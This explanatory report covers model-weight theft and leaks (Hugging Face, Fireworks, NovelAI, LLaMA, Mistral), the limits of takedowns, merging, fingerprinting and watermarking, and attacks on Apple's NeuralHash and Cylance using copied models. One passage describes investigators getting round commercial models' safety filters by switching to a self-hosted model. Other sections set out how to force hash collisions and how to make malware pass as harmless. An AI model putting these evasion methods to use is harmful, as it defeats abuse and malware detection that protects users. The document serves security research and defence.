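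A check for alterations can't show whether someone copied a customer's private model. Hugging Face did not list private models among the things the intruders had accessed, but on 16 July it was still assessing whether they had reached any customer or partner data. Its notice therefore doesn't rule out the theft of a model. The company advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

The intruders had enough time to copy very large files. They spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's later report, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In that time, a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 27 TB, or thirteen models of a trillion parameters each. Hugging Face mentioned no such transfer in its notice.

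Hugging Face detected the break-in with software that collects security alerts and uses a language model to separate serious alerts from routine ones. Several alerts together revealed the intrusion. The company afterwards changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that an alert had waited over the weekend.

Its investigators then had more than 17,000 logged events to examine. They first tried commercial language models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running it themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

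The number of events is a poor measure of how much the intruders took. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the later report's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Some of these were steps through other companies' systems on the way to Hugging Face. A program that tries one small thing after another produces thousands of log entries, while a human thief with the right token might need only one request to download a model.

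### The two breaches at Fireworks in October 2026

Fireworks had two breaches within three weeks. Most of the dates below come from David (2026), *Fireworks AI Breach*, which compiles them from notices by Fireworks and its customers. The date of the first notice and the time of detection on 24 October come from 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The entry for 6 November comes from Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

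| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to access Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first notice and informs Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 23 October | An outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research and development machines has a security incident |
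| 24 October | An intruder reaches those machines through the provider and runs an unauthorised program; Fireworks detects this the same day |
| 29 October | A tampered program appears in Cursor's marketplace |
| 2 November | Fireworks informs Notion of an incident |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have accessed customer data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an updated notice covering both breaches |

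In the early October breach, the intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. The variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, and contained keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* reports that the credentials belonged to an employee. According to David, Fireworks still hadn't explained by mid-November how the intruder got them.

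On 24 October the intruder got in because of an incident at another provider, from which Fireworks had rented its development machines. The insurer in the example might have checked Fireworks' security carefully without knowing that this provider existed.

Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models and leaves the victims to pay for the computing time. It is less clear whether the same group carried out both breaches. Claims Journal reports that the evidence linked a criminal group to the early October breach and that Fireworks did not say who was behind the later one. But Greig quotes the updated notice, in which "the unauthorized third party" used the cloud provider on 24 October, which suggests a single intruder.

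### Whether the Fireworks intruders took model weights

The updated notice of 9 November, as quoted by Claims Journal, confirms that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. David also says that this breach affected incomplete weights. Fireworks reported "additional customer data impact" for 24 October, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that tens of thousands of files were involved, some with customer data, but neither statement mentions weights.

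Other accounts are easy to misread. Cybernews writes that the breaches compromised customers' model weights, but doesn't say which breach did so or that the models were incomplete. The Russian business site Инк begins the story on 23 October, so its readers would naturally connect the weights with the cloud provider.

The finding also reversed what Fireworks had first told customers. In a notice sent in October, three days after the discovery, the company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. Investigators had probably seen only part of the logs by then, and a customer who took the notice to mean that no access had occurred would have been wrong. Fireworks issued the correction 34 days after the discovery.

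It is unclear whether the intruder copied the weights. The notice uses the word "impacted", which could mean anything from opening a folder to downloading its contents. 杨 lists the weights among data that someone accessed illegally, which is more specific but still doesn't establish a download. The notice therefore supports the claim that an intruder reached customers' weights. Theft is likely enough to worry those customers, but it is unproven.

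An incomplete model can still be worth stealing. If "incomplete" means that training had not finished, the files were checkpoints, and a checkpoint from halfway through a fine-tuning run may do most of what the finished model does. If it means that part of a file was missing, the weights might be useless. Fireworks' customers mostly build on published models, so a stolen adapter could be enough to run a customer's model. An adapter for a 140 GB model might take up only 560 MB, which a thief could copy in under five seconds at 1 gigabit a second.

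A group that sells access to language models may have had little interest in a half-trained claims model, but other criminals have used stolen models for extortion. In the second quarter of 2026, they stole models and other AI data from companies in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media, and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports this from Google's research on criminal groups, but doesn't say how many companies lost models or whether any paid.

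### What happened at Cursor, Notion and Uber

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket the two companies used to share data. An attacker used the key to copy the bucket's contents, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The bucket held records of users' sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025, and some records still contained passwords or keys. Cursor said under 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed.

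Even with this tiny share, the attacker could use the credentials to get into some of Cursor's online tools, where he found archived code, customer support data and more credentials. Cursor detected the activity through its monitoring and revoked Fireworks' key, but by then the attacker had a credential for publishing in Cursor's marketplace, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains. On 29 October he used it to publish a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

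The copy was online for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. It tried to give the attacker remote access to their computers, although Cursor said a key step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. Many of these users were probably programmers with no account at Fireworks. They were at risk because a key leaked there had led to a second set of credentials, which led to a third.

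Attackers stole transcripts of users' conversations with the AI assistant of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats* traces the theft to the break-in through the cloud provider and reports that the transcripts included everything the user had typed and the model's replies. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most could not be linked to a particular customer.

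Fireworks said it had no evidence of exposed prompts or answers from its inference service, which by default keeps no such data. Notion's loss may be consistent with that statement, because Notion also used Fireworks to sort conversations into categories for a feature called Insights. A job like this may work on stored files, which a statement about live requests wouldn't cover. Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November, ten days after the breach.

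An attacker stole the names, addresses, birth dates and driving licence numbers of Uber drivers, and Uber notified nearly 150,000 of them, according to Инк. The data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, David reports from Uber's notices. The attacker logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials, and Uber's alerts never went off. Da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* quotes Uber's statement to the press that Fireworks "had access to some Uber data". Uber cut the connections on the day Fireworks informed it, two days after the attacker accessed the data.

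In these statements, none of the three companies reported losing a model, although Uber trains custom models at Fireworks. David also cautions that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

### How the break-ins compare

| | Hugging Face, July | Fireworks, early October | Fireworks, 24 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | a malicious dataset that ran code | misused internal credentials | an outside cloud provider |
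| Time to detection | up to about two and a half days | unknown | the same day |
| Customers' model weights | none reported on 16 July | unfinished weights in some accounts | none specified |

Nobody can calculate how long the early October breach went undetected, because Fireworks hasn't said when the misuse began. Its fast detection on 24 October did little for Notion, because a customer can't replace a stolen key or warn its own users until it knows about the theft. Notion heard of an incident nine days after the detection, and of possible access to its customers' data four days after that.

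Thieves move much faster. Wiz followed two companies whose keys had leaked through one of the platforms attacked that autumn. According to Infobae, someone tested each key within 30 minutes, but heavy use began only after four days in one case and seven in the other. A customer who learned of the theft on the second day could still have prevented most of the misuse. The same warning would come too late to protect model files, because a thief could test the key within half an hour and then copy a 140 GB model in 19 minutes.

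### What customers could have done beforehand

A customer can limit in advance what a thief could do with a stolen key. The insurer could give its host a key that reads only one folder, works only from the host's network and expires after an hour. A thief who stole such a key at a random moment would have half an hour to use it, on average. If he were still inside the host's systems, he could collect the next key and use it from there, so these limits work best against someone who has copied the keys and left. Cursor's bucket was already read-only, which kept the attacker from changing its contents but not from reading them.

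Some storage providers don't offer keys this narrow. Scott Piper of Wiz compared six smaller cloud companies in a study summarised by the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Only three, Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Nebius, offered keys limited to reading or to particular buckets, and only DigitalOcean and Nebius could log access to individual files. A customer of the other providers may have to give its host a key with full access to its storage, and might not be able to tell afterwards which files a thief had read.

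Sending less data also helps, even if the intruder has full control of the host. In October 2026, Cursor's bucket still held session records from 2025. If a program had removed passwords before the upload, the attacker could not have used them to get into Cursor's other tools. The insurer could replace names and policy numbers in the claims letters with invented ones before training. The model would then also have fewer real details to memorise, so a thief who stole the weights would learn less about the claimants.

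The insurer can keep its training data and old checkpoints in its own storage and give the host access only while a training job runs. This would have protected checkpoints from earlier runs, but not those from a run in progress during the break-in. It also can't protect the finished model, because the host needs the weights to answer requests. If the insurer can't accept that risk, it has to run the model on machines it controls, at a higher cost and with whatever security its own staff can provide.

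## The NovelAI theft of 2022 and what happened to the stolen model

Fireworks' statements left open whether the intruder had copied any weights. Anlatan's image model was certainly copied, because strangers were soon running it on their own computers. Anlatan, an American company, operates NovelAI, a subscription website that helps users write stories. On 3 October 2022 it added a feature that generates pictures from written descriptions, and three days later it announced a break-in.

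### What Anlatan confirmed and what others reported

Anlatan had made its image model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a large collection of anime pictures. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights that August. On 6 October, Anlatan announced that someone had accessed its GitHub repository and "secondary repositories" without permission, and that source code had leaked.

Eight weeks later, Anlatan (2022) gave the clearest confirmation that the model had been stolen along with the code. In a takedown notice to GitHub, the company complained that it had caught the same user for the second time "distributing our model and development code". The sender of such a notice swears to its accuracy under penalty of perjury, so it is stronger evidence than a forum post.

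Most other details come from users and the press. According to Analytics India Magazine's *When Stability AI Went Rogue On Reddit Rampage*, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan extracted the model with "an exploit on GitHub", and copies then spread until anyone could make images that had been reserved for paying customers. The spread is well supported, but the account of the break-in is weaker because "an exploit" could mean anything from a flaw in the website to a stolen password, and the person who posted the files may not have taken them. By December 2022, Anlatan had not revealed how the intruder got in.

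The leak also led Anlatan to accuse a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 of theft. He had written a free program that many people used to run Stable Diffusion, and some of its code matched Anlatan's. Analytics India Magazine calls the accusation unfounded and reports that his code had been public before NovelAI's. Stability AI nevertheless distanced itself from him, and the link to his program disappeared from the main Reddit forum for Stable Diffusion.

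### How a code repository leads to the model file

The model was probably not among the ordinary code files. Stable Diffusion had about 1.07 billion parameters at the time, which take up 4.3 GB at 4 bytes each. GitHub rejects ordinary files of more than 100 MB and offers separate storage for larger ones, but many teams keep their models in a storage bucket instead. Anlatan's "secondary repositories" may have been buckets of this kind, though the company didn't specify. A 4.3 GB file takes 34 seconds to copy at 1 gigabit a second.

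A thief who has the code often knows where to find the model. Suppose the insurer keeps the program for its inference server in a private repository. The program needs settings that name the bucket and the model file, and a script that starts the server and gives it a credential for the bucket. If an engineer has typed the credential into the script, anyone who copies the repository can download the model. Even if the engineer later deletes the credential from the script, it stays in the repository's history, which keeps earlier versions of every file.

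The insurer could keep the credential in a separate service for secrets and put only the credential's name in the script. A thief who can only read the repository would then learn where the model is but couldn't open the bucket. If he can also change the code, he may not need the credential, because a system that installs new versions automatically would run his changes with its own permissions.

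Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, exposed this kind of collection in April 2020. PromptRiskDB's *Acquire Public AI Artifacts*, which copies MITRE's record of the case, describes a repository that required a password but let anyone register an account. An outside researcher registered and found production credentials, copies of Clearview's applications, and keys to storage buckets holding 70,000 video samples. The record doesn't list the face recognition model among the contents. According to the record, though, someone with access to the training data could have made the model misidentify people of their choice.

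Companies were still keeping such things together in 2026. In May a malicious extension for a code editor collected a developer's credentials, and the attacker used them to clone about 3,800 of GitHub's own private repositories. Sophos' *github internal repositories breached* reports that the repositories held source code, deployment scripts and internal configuration. GitHub replaced its critical secrets on the day it detected the breach. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group that offered GitHub's data for sale, also took 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected.

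### Takedown notices

Anlatan could not recover its model by improving its security, so it asked websites to remove the copies. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright holder can notify a website that a user has posted infringing material, and the website normally removes it to avoid liability. Hugging Face lists a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November 2022, and the notice to GitHub followed on 30 November. By then the model had been circulating for almost eight weeks.

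GitHub publishes every valid takedown notice after removing personal details, so Anlatan's notice is public. Anlatan complained that the repository contained a copy of its backend code, which runs on the company's servers, and that the repository's front page linked to downloads of the leaked software. Removing the repository would therefore remove the copied code and the links, but not the files they led to. The repository's name suggests that it also offered a version for graphics chips with little memory, so that people with cheaper computers could use the model.

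Anlatan had to list 23 forks of the repository. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that GitHub doesn't automatically disable forks when it disables the original, and that it gives users a chance to fix the problem before it removes anything. These rules protect people who are wrongly accused, as AUTOMATIC1111 may have been. They also mean that the owner has to find each copy and send another notice for any fork created after the first one.

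It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all, since a training procedure produces them rather than a person. Copied source code is a much safer basis for a complaint.

Anthropic, a company with far more resources, had a similar experience in 2026 when it accidentally published the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code. The leak included more than half a million lines of code but no model weights. Thousands of repositories were removed after takedown notices, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026). TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'* reported that week that the code was still spreading across GitHub.

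*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan community that makes fake nude images of real people. It collected 4,216 working links to models, of which 1,451 led to models that their publishers described as sexual. The community shared 98.7% of the sexual models through one public archive. Almost everything it shared there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, another site for sharing models, and 63.0% had been deleted from the original site at least once but could still be downloaded. The share among all models must be lower, because the archive exists to preserve deleted models. Still, deletion by the original host often fails to make a model unavailable, and the study advises hosts to concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

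### Why nobody can reverse a leak

A takedown campaign has to reach every copy, and a single survivor is enough to start again. If there are 1,000 copies and each removal succeeds with a probability of 99%, ten copies remain on average. The chance that none remains is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. Even this assumes that the owner knows about all 1,000. Copies on private disks don't appear in any search, and people who exchange files directly between their computers don't need a host that could receive a notice.

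The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, and adds that these developers can't guarantee that users will install a corrected version. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can repair a flaw for everyone at once. If a thief publishes the model, the company can still repair its own copy, but the stolen copies and any programs built on them keep the flaw.

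Takedown notices are of limited use, but they make a stolen model harder to find for people who would otherwise have paid, and they discourage businesses that want customers and investors from offering it openly. This works as long as people can recognise the model.

### Merging and further training

The NovelAI model soon became difficult to recognise because people mixed it with others. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. Take the spam filter from the first section, with weights 1.2, 1.6 and −5, and suppose a thief merges it with another filter whose weights are 0.8, 2.0 and −4:

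$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.2,\ 1.6,\ -5)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8,\ 2.0,\ -4)=(1.0,\ 1.8,\ -4.5)$$

The merged filter still blocks the spam message from that section, with a score of 1.2, but none of its weights appears in the stolen filter. Merging works on large models if they descend from the same public model, because their tables then have the same dimensions and weights in the same position do roughly the same job. It needs no training data and takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

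Further training has an effect similar to merging, since it shifts many weights slightly. Either change gives the file a new checksum, so a host that blocks only uploads matching the stolen file's checksum will let the altered version through. Someone who merges that version again may not know that it contains stolen weights. Forum users have described the NovelAI model as the ancestor of most anime models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is their impression rather than a count, but it is consistent with how easily such models can be merged.

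*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) tested whether a merge passes on what a model has learned. It merged two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one trained to draw a character called Animate and the other to draw in the style of *The Simpsons*. The merged model could draw Animate, but the *Simpsons* version could already reproduce the character before the merge, so the pictures don't show how much of that ability came from the first version.

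The same work proposes a defence, MergeGuard, which alters a model's weights so that the model keeps working but loses quality when someone merges it with another. In a programming test, MergeGuard often cut the merged model's performance by more than half. The owner has to protect every copy, including old checkpoints, before the theft. The defence does not stop a thief from running the model as it is.

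### What fingerprints and watermarks can prove

Merging hides a model's origin from its users, but the original owner may still be able to detect it. One method uses a fingerprint, a pattern that the model has anyway as a result of its training. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the public starting model, $\delta$ for the changes that the owner's training made to them and $\eta$ for the changes in some other fine-tuned model. A merge that gives the stolen model a share $a$ then has the weights

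$$\theta_m=\theta_0+a\,\delta+(1-a)\,\eta$$

The owner knows $\theta_0$ and $\delta$. He subtracts the public weights from those of the suspicious model and measures how far the remainder points in the direction of his own changes:

$$\hat a=\frac{(\theta_m-\theta_0)\cdot\delta}{\delta\cdot\delta}=a+(1-a)\,\frac{\eta\cdot\delta}{\delta\cdot\delta}$$

If the two sets of changes are equally large and unrelated, the last term is tiny. For 860 million weights, roughly the number in the part of Stable Diffusion that generates the image, it would typically be around 0.00003. A result of 0.3 would then mean that about 30% of the merged model came from the owner's model. Subtracting the public weights is essential because all fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion resemble one another, even when none of them is stolen.

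In practice, however, the changes made to two models are seldom unrelated. Two companies that train the same public model on the same anime pictures will change many weights in similar ways, so a model with no stolen weights could also score well above zero. The owner therefore needs to run the same comparison on models known not to come from the stolen one. Repeated merging makes the theft harder to detect. If each merge halves the stolen share, about 3% remains after five merges, which may be less than the resemblance between models with no stolen weights. A thief can also rearrange the weights within each layer so that the model's output stays the same but a simple comparison of the weights fails.

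The owner also needs the suspicious file, which a company that sells access to a model won't hand over. He can prepare for this by deliberately adding a mark to his model, called a watermark. Suppose he trains a language model to answer each of 20 secret nonsense questions with a particular nonsense answer. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each of these answers, the chance that it gives five or more is about one in 65 billion. So the watermark could lose three quarters of its answers through merging and further training and still be convincing. It fails if the thief removes the remaining answers with more training, or if his service filters out strange questions.

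Even a perfect match shows only that one model descends from another, not who copied the file or when. A thief could train his own secret answers into the stolen model and claim to be its owner, so the real owner needs a record of his questions dated before the theft. If an owner gives copies to several parties and watermarks each one differently, the mark in a leaked copy points to its recipient. But an intruder who takes the master copy from the owner's storage gets a file without such a mark.

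### The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

Individual marks are mainly useful against people who are allowed to have the file. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked quickly, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recounts, and by early March anyone could find a copy. Presumably someone with approved access had passed them on. No one had to break into Meta's storage, because Meta was sending out the files.

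A Mistral model was leaked in much the same way in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. He didn't say how the watermark worked or whether it had helped the company identify the customer. The watermark did not prevent the upload or give Mistral a way to recover the copies.

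For the owner, these leaks ended like the NovelAI theft, with copies on strangers' computers. Better locks on the owner's storage would not have helped Meta or Mistral. The number of recipients matters more. If 1,000 researchers each have a 0.1% chance of passing the file on, whether on purpose or by carelessness, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

With ten recipients it is about 1%. An owner who can't accept such a risk can run the model on his own machines and let outsiders send it questions. Many researchers can't work that way because they want to study or change the weights, which is why Meta distributed the files.

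Meta released later Llama models with open weights. The leak may have contributed to this decision, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want many developers to use its models.

### What the theft cost NovelAI

NovelAI survived the theft and kept selling subscriptions, but it lost exclusive use of its first image model. Outsiders can't calculate how much income it lost, because the image feature was only three days old when Anlatan announced the break-in, so there were no earlier sales to compare with, and many people who used the stolen model would never have paid for it.

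The damage was limited partly because subscribers also paid for the writing tools and for not having to own a powerful graphics chip, and partly because the stolen model became outdated. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, the first version drew pictures of 512 by 768 pixels by default, while the second drew 832 by 1,216, about two and a half times as many pixels. The third used a newer public model as its base. Anlatan trained the fourth without relying on a public model such as Stable Diffusion.

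NovelAI eventually published the weights of the full first version of its model for research and personal use, apparently in August 2024, under licences that forbid commercial use. The release leaves out the component that reads the user's description, but users can copy that from the original Stable Diffusion. By then Anlatan no longer offered the model to subscribers, so the company lost little by publishing it. The release also makes fingerprints less useful as evidence of the theft, because a model that descends from NovelAI's first version may now come from the licensed copy.

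The theft of the fourth version would probably do more harm, because Anlatan paid for all of its training and a competitor could not start from the same place for free. The insurer would be worse off in another way, because its claims model may have memorised details of people's illnesses, whereas Anlatan trained its stolen model largely on pictures already on a public website. Even if the insurer trained a better model the following year, any memorised details would still be in the stolen one.

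## Models copied out of phones and security products

Someone had to break into Anlatan's systems to get its image model. Many other companies send their models to every customer, inside a phone's operating system, an app or an antivirus program. Anyone who wants to copy such a model can buy the product or download it for free, then take it apart on their own computer, where the maker can't watch them.

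Makers accept this risk for practical reasons. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of Android apps, points out that a model on the phone works without a network connection and responds fast enough for live video. It also keeps the user's photos off the company's servers and saves the company the cost of processing every request on a server. But many of these models are meant to stop people from doing things such as sending illegal pictures or spreading malicious programs, and those people can use the weights to calculate an input that fools the model.

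### How Apple's image fingerprint worked

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would reduce each photo to a short fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of images that child protection agencies had identified. Apple trained a model called NeuralHash to produce these fingerprints. They are perceptual hashes, which stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A checksum wouldn't work because it changes completely if a single pixel changes.

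Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe the calculation. A network with 1.8 million parameters turns the picture into a list of 128 numbers, $z$. A fixed table $B$ turns that list into 96 numbers, and the sign of each one gives one bit of the fingerprint:

$$y = Bz, \qquad h_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

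Suppose $z$ has only two numbers, 0.30 and −0.10, and one row of the table is (1, 2). Then $y$ is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the bit is 1. If a slight edit to the picture moves $z$ to (0.26, −0.14), $y$ becomes −0.02 and the bit flips to 0. The weights show which pixel changes would flip a given bit.

NeuralHash's weights were already on people's phones before the announcement. Schneier (2021), in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, noted that the model was part of iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system released months earlier. A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it there, rebuilt it in Python and published his findings. By the time the news spread on 18 August, another user had produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

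Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition tools, then found two pairs of distinct, unaltered pictures, each pair sharing a fingerprint. NeuralHash is meant to give similar pictures similar fingerprints, so it evidently doesn't assign them at random. If it did, the chance of finding even one matching pair among 100 million pictures would be about one in 16 trillion, because there are $2^{96}$ possible fingerprints, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Apple had reported three false matches in a test that compared 100 million images with a database of known abuse images, not with one another.

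### What a copy of NeuralHash made possible

Struppek and colleagues copied NeuralHash from a Mac and converted it to a standard format that let them calculate gradients. To check the conversion, they fingerprinted 100,000 pictures with their version and with another converted copy. The two sets of fingerprints differed by a single bit.

They first tried to give harmless pictures the fingerprints of unrelated ones. They used 20,580 photographs of dogs in place of the list of abuse images. For each of 10,000 other pictures, they picked the dog photograph with the closest fingerprint and adjusted the other picture's pixels step by step until all 96 bits matched. They also tried altering pictures so that their fingerprints would no longer match a list.

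| Goal | Success rate | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Match the fingerprint of a dog photo | 90.81% | 1,190 steps |
| Change the fingerprint, using any pixel | 100% | about 5 steps |
| Change it, using only pixels along edges | 99.95% | about 150 steps |
| Change it, using as few pixels as possible | 98.21% | 21.5 pixels altered |

Forcing a match often left patches of colour in the picture, some of them conspicuous, while the changes that only broke a match were almost invisible. The attacks that broke a match counted as successful if they flipped a single bit of the fingerprint, which is enough when the system requires an exact match, as Apple's did according to MacRumors. A system could also accept fingerprints that differ in a few bits, so Struppek and colleagues repeated the unrestricted attack until more than half the bits had flipped. It still worked on every picture, with only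 a slight loss of quality.

Some evasion needs no copy of the model. Flipping a picture horizontally changed 29% of the bits on average, and turning it by one degree changed more than 5%. A sender could flip a picture, and the recipient could flip it back. The copied weights also let an attacker make changes too small to see and, more importantly, force matches that nobody could plausibly find by trying edits at random.

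The researchers also used the copy to test how much can be learned about a picture from its fingerprint. They fingerprinted 732,000 pictures in 1,000 categories and trained a second model to predict the category from the fingerprint alone. It was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This accuracy is poor for a single picture, but an observer with thousands of fingerprints from one phone could learn something about its owner.

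### Apple's reply

Apple told the news site Motherboard that the developer had copied a generic version, not the final one. It said it had deliberately included the algorithm in the operating system so that researchers could check it. An account would be flagged only after 30 matches. A second, secret algorithm on Apple's servers would then check the pictures, and after that a person would review them.

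Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have the same weakness. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought the forced matches would do little harm, and MacRumors quotes him as saying attackers could only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images". Weaver said even that would require the secret fingerprints of the abuse images and more than 30 altered pictures on one account. Struppek and colleagues point out that a criminal who owns such images could fingerprint them himself, and that some of them would probably be on the list. The second requirement is easy to meet at a success rate of 91%, since 35 starting pictures would yield about 32 matches.

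Apple's second algorithm is the better defence against forced matches, because an attacker can't copy a model that never leaves the server. Struppek and colleagues agree that such a check would help, but it only works if Apple can see the pictures, which weakens the promise of privacy. It also doesn't prevent evasion, because a picture that fails to match on the phone doesn't count towards the 30, so the server never examines it.

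Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody has tried these attacks on the complete system. The researchers broke the part that Apple had installed on customers' devices, and the objections to their work concern the rest of the system.

### A malware detector with a bias

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass Cylance, a BlackBerry antivirus product that companies were already using to protect their computers. Cylance used a trained model to judge whether a program was malicious. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight had wanted to test a product that relied mainly on machine learning. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download, and the whole project took about a week. They had also tried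 to get a competing product, CrowdStrike, but found that harder.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes what they found in the installed product. Cylance measured 7,000 features of a program and passed them through three tables of weights to get a score, from −1,000 for the most malicious programs to +1,000 for the most harmless. The dimensions of the tables give the number of weights:

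$$7{,}000 \times 256 + 256 \times 256 + 256 \times 1 = 1{,}857{,}792$$

At 4 bytes each, that is about 7 MB, roughly the size of NeuralHash. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the key was readable in the product's own code. The researchers didn't need the key at first, because they wrote a small program that passed files to Cylance's scoring component, which loaded the encrypted model and returned the score. This let them test as many files as they liked without Cylance knowing.

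They then studied how the product arrived at its scores. Many features depended on details that anyone can change without affecting what a program does. Details typical of one popular, harmless program raised a file's score enough to outweigh thousands of signs that the file was malicious. Skylight suspected that Cylance had once flagged that program by mistake and overcorrected. The effect was like that of the nonsense word in the tampered spam filter, except that nobody had created it on purpose.

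The researchers raised a hacking tool's Cylance score from −852 to 999 by adding such details. They report success with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. In a larger test, 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) passed as harmless. The altered programs also ran on machines that Cylance was protecting, and no other part of the product stopped them.

BlackBerry (2019) replied within three days that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way around one of the product's components in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that warns about software flaws, reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the bypass worked 50% of the time in BlackBerry's own tests. It added that an attacker would need little effort either way. At a 50% success rate, an attacker needs two malicious programs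 on average to get one through, and can test in private which one works.

BlackBerry's fix made the component that measures the features look for signs of tampering, made the model check whether a few features were dominating the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry could correct the scoring on its own servers before sending the new version to customers' computers. In September, BlackBerry (2019) reported that SE Labs, an outside testing company, had altered malicious programs at BlackBerry's request, using Skylight's method and others, and that the updated product caught every one. Skylight Cyber wrote on 7 September that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it had not been able to check the business edition.

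Blocking one set of tell-tale details is much easier than removing the underlying weakness. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that a thorough repair would mean choosing new features, retraining the model and testing it again. The CERT Coordination Center said the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering and advised customers to keep other kinds of protection. BlackBerry also had to send the repaired product to the same customers' computers, where anyone could spend another week studying it.

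### How many Android apps left their models open

The Cylance and NeuralHash researchers each examined a single product. Sun and colleagues looked at 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained trained models. They then tested whether the model files were encrypted by measuring each file's entropy, which shows how evenly it uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If $p_i$ is the share of bytes with value $i$, the entropy is

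$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A file has an entropy of 8 if it uses all 256 byte values equally often, and 4 if it uses only 16 of them equally often. Encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models had an entropy very close to 8, while ordinary ones were typically between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files can also look random, and the researchers identified these separately.

In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the models had no encryption, so anyone could copy them by downloading the app and unpacking it. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models protected them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores. The difference seems to depend largely on the supplier. Many Chinese apps used models from SenseTime, a face-recognition company, and over 79% of the apps with SenseTime's software had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of the apps built with Google's free TensorFlow.

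The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from apps running on their own phones. They selected 82 apps but could trigger the machine-learning feature in only 29, partly because some of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (they report 66%). Because suppliers sell the same model to many customers, those 18 recoveries affected 347 apps.

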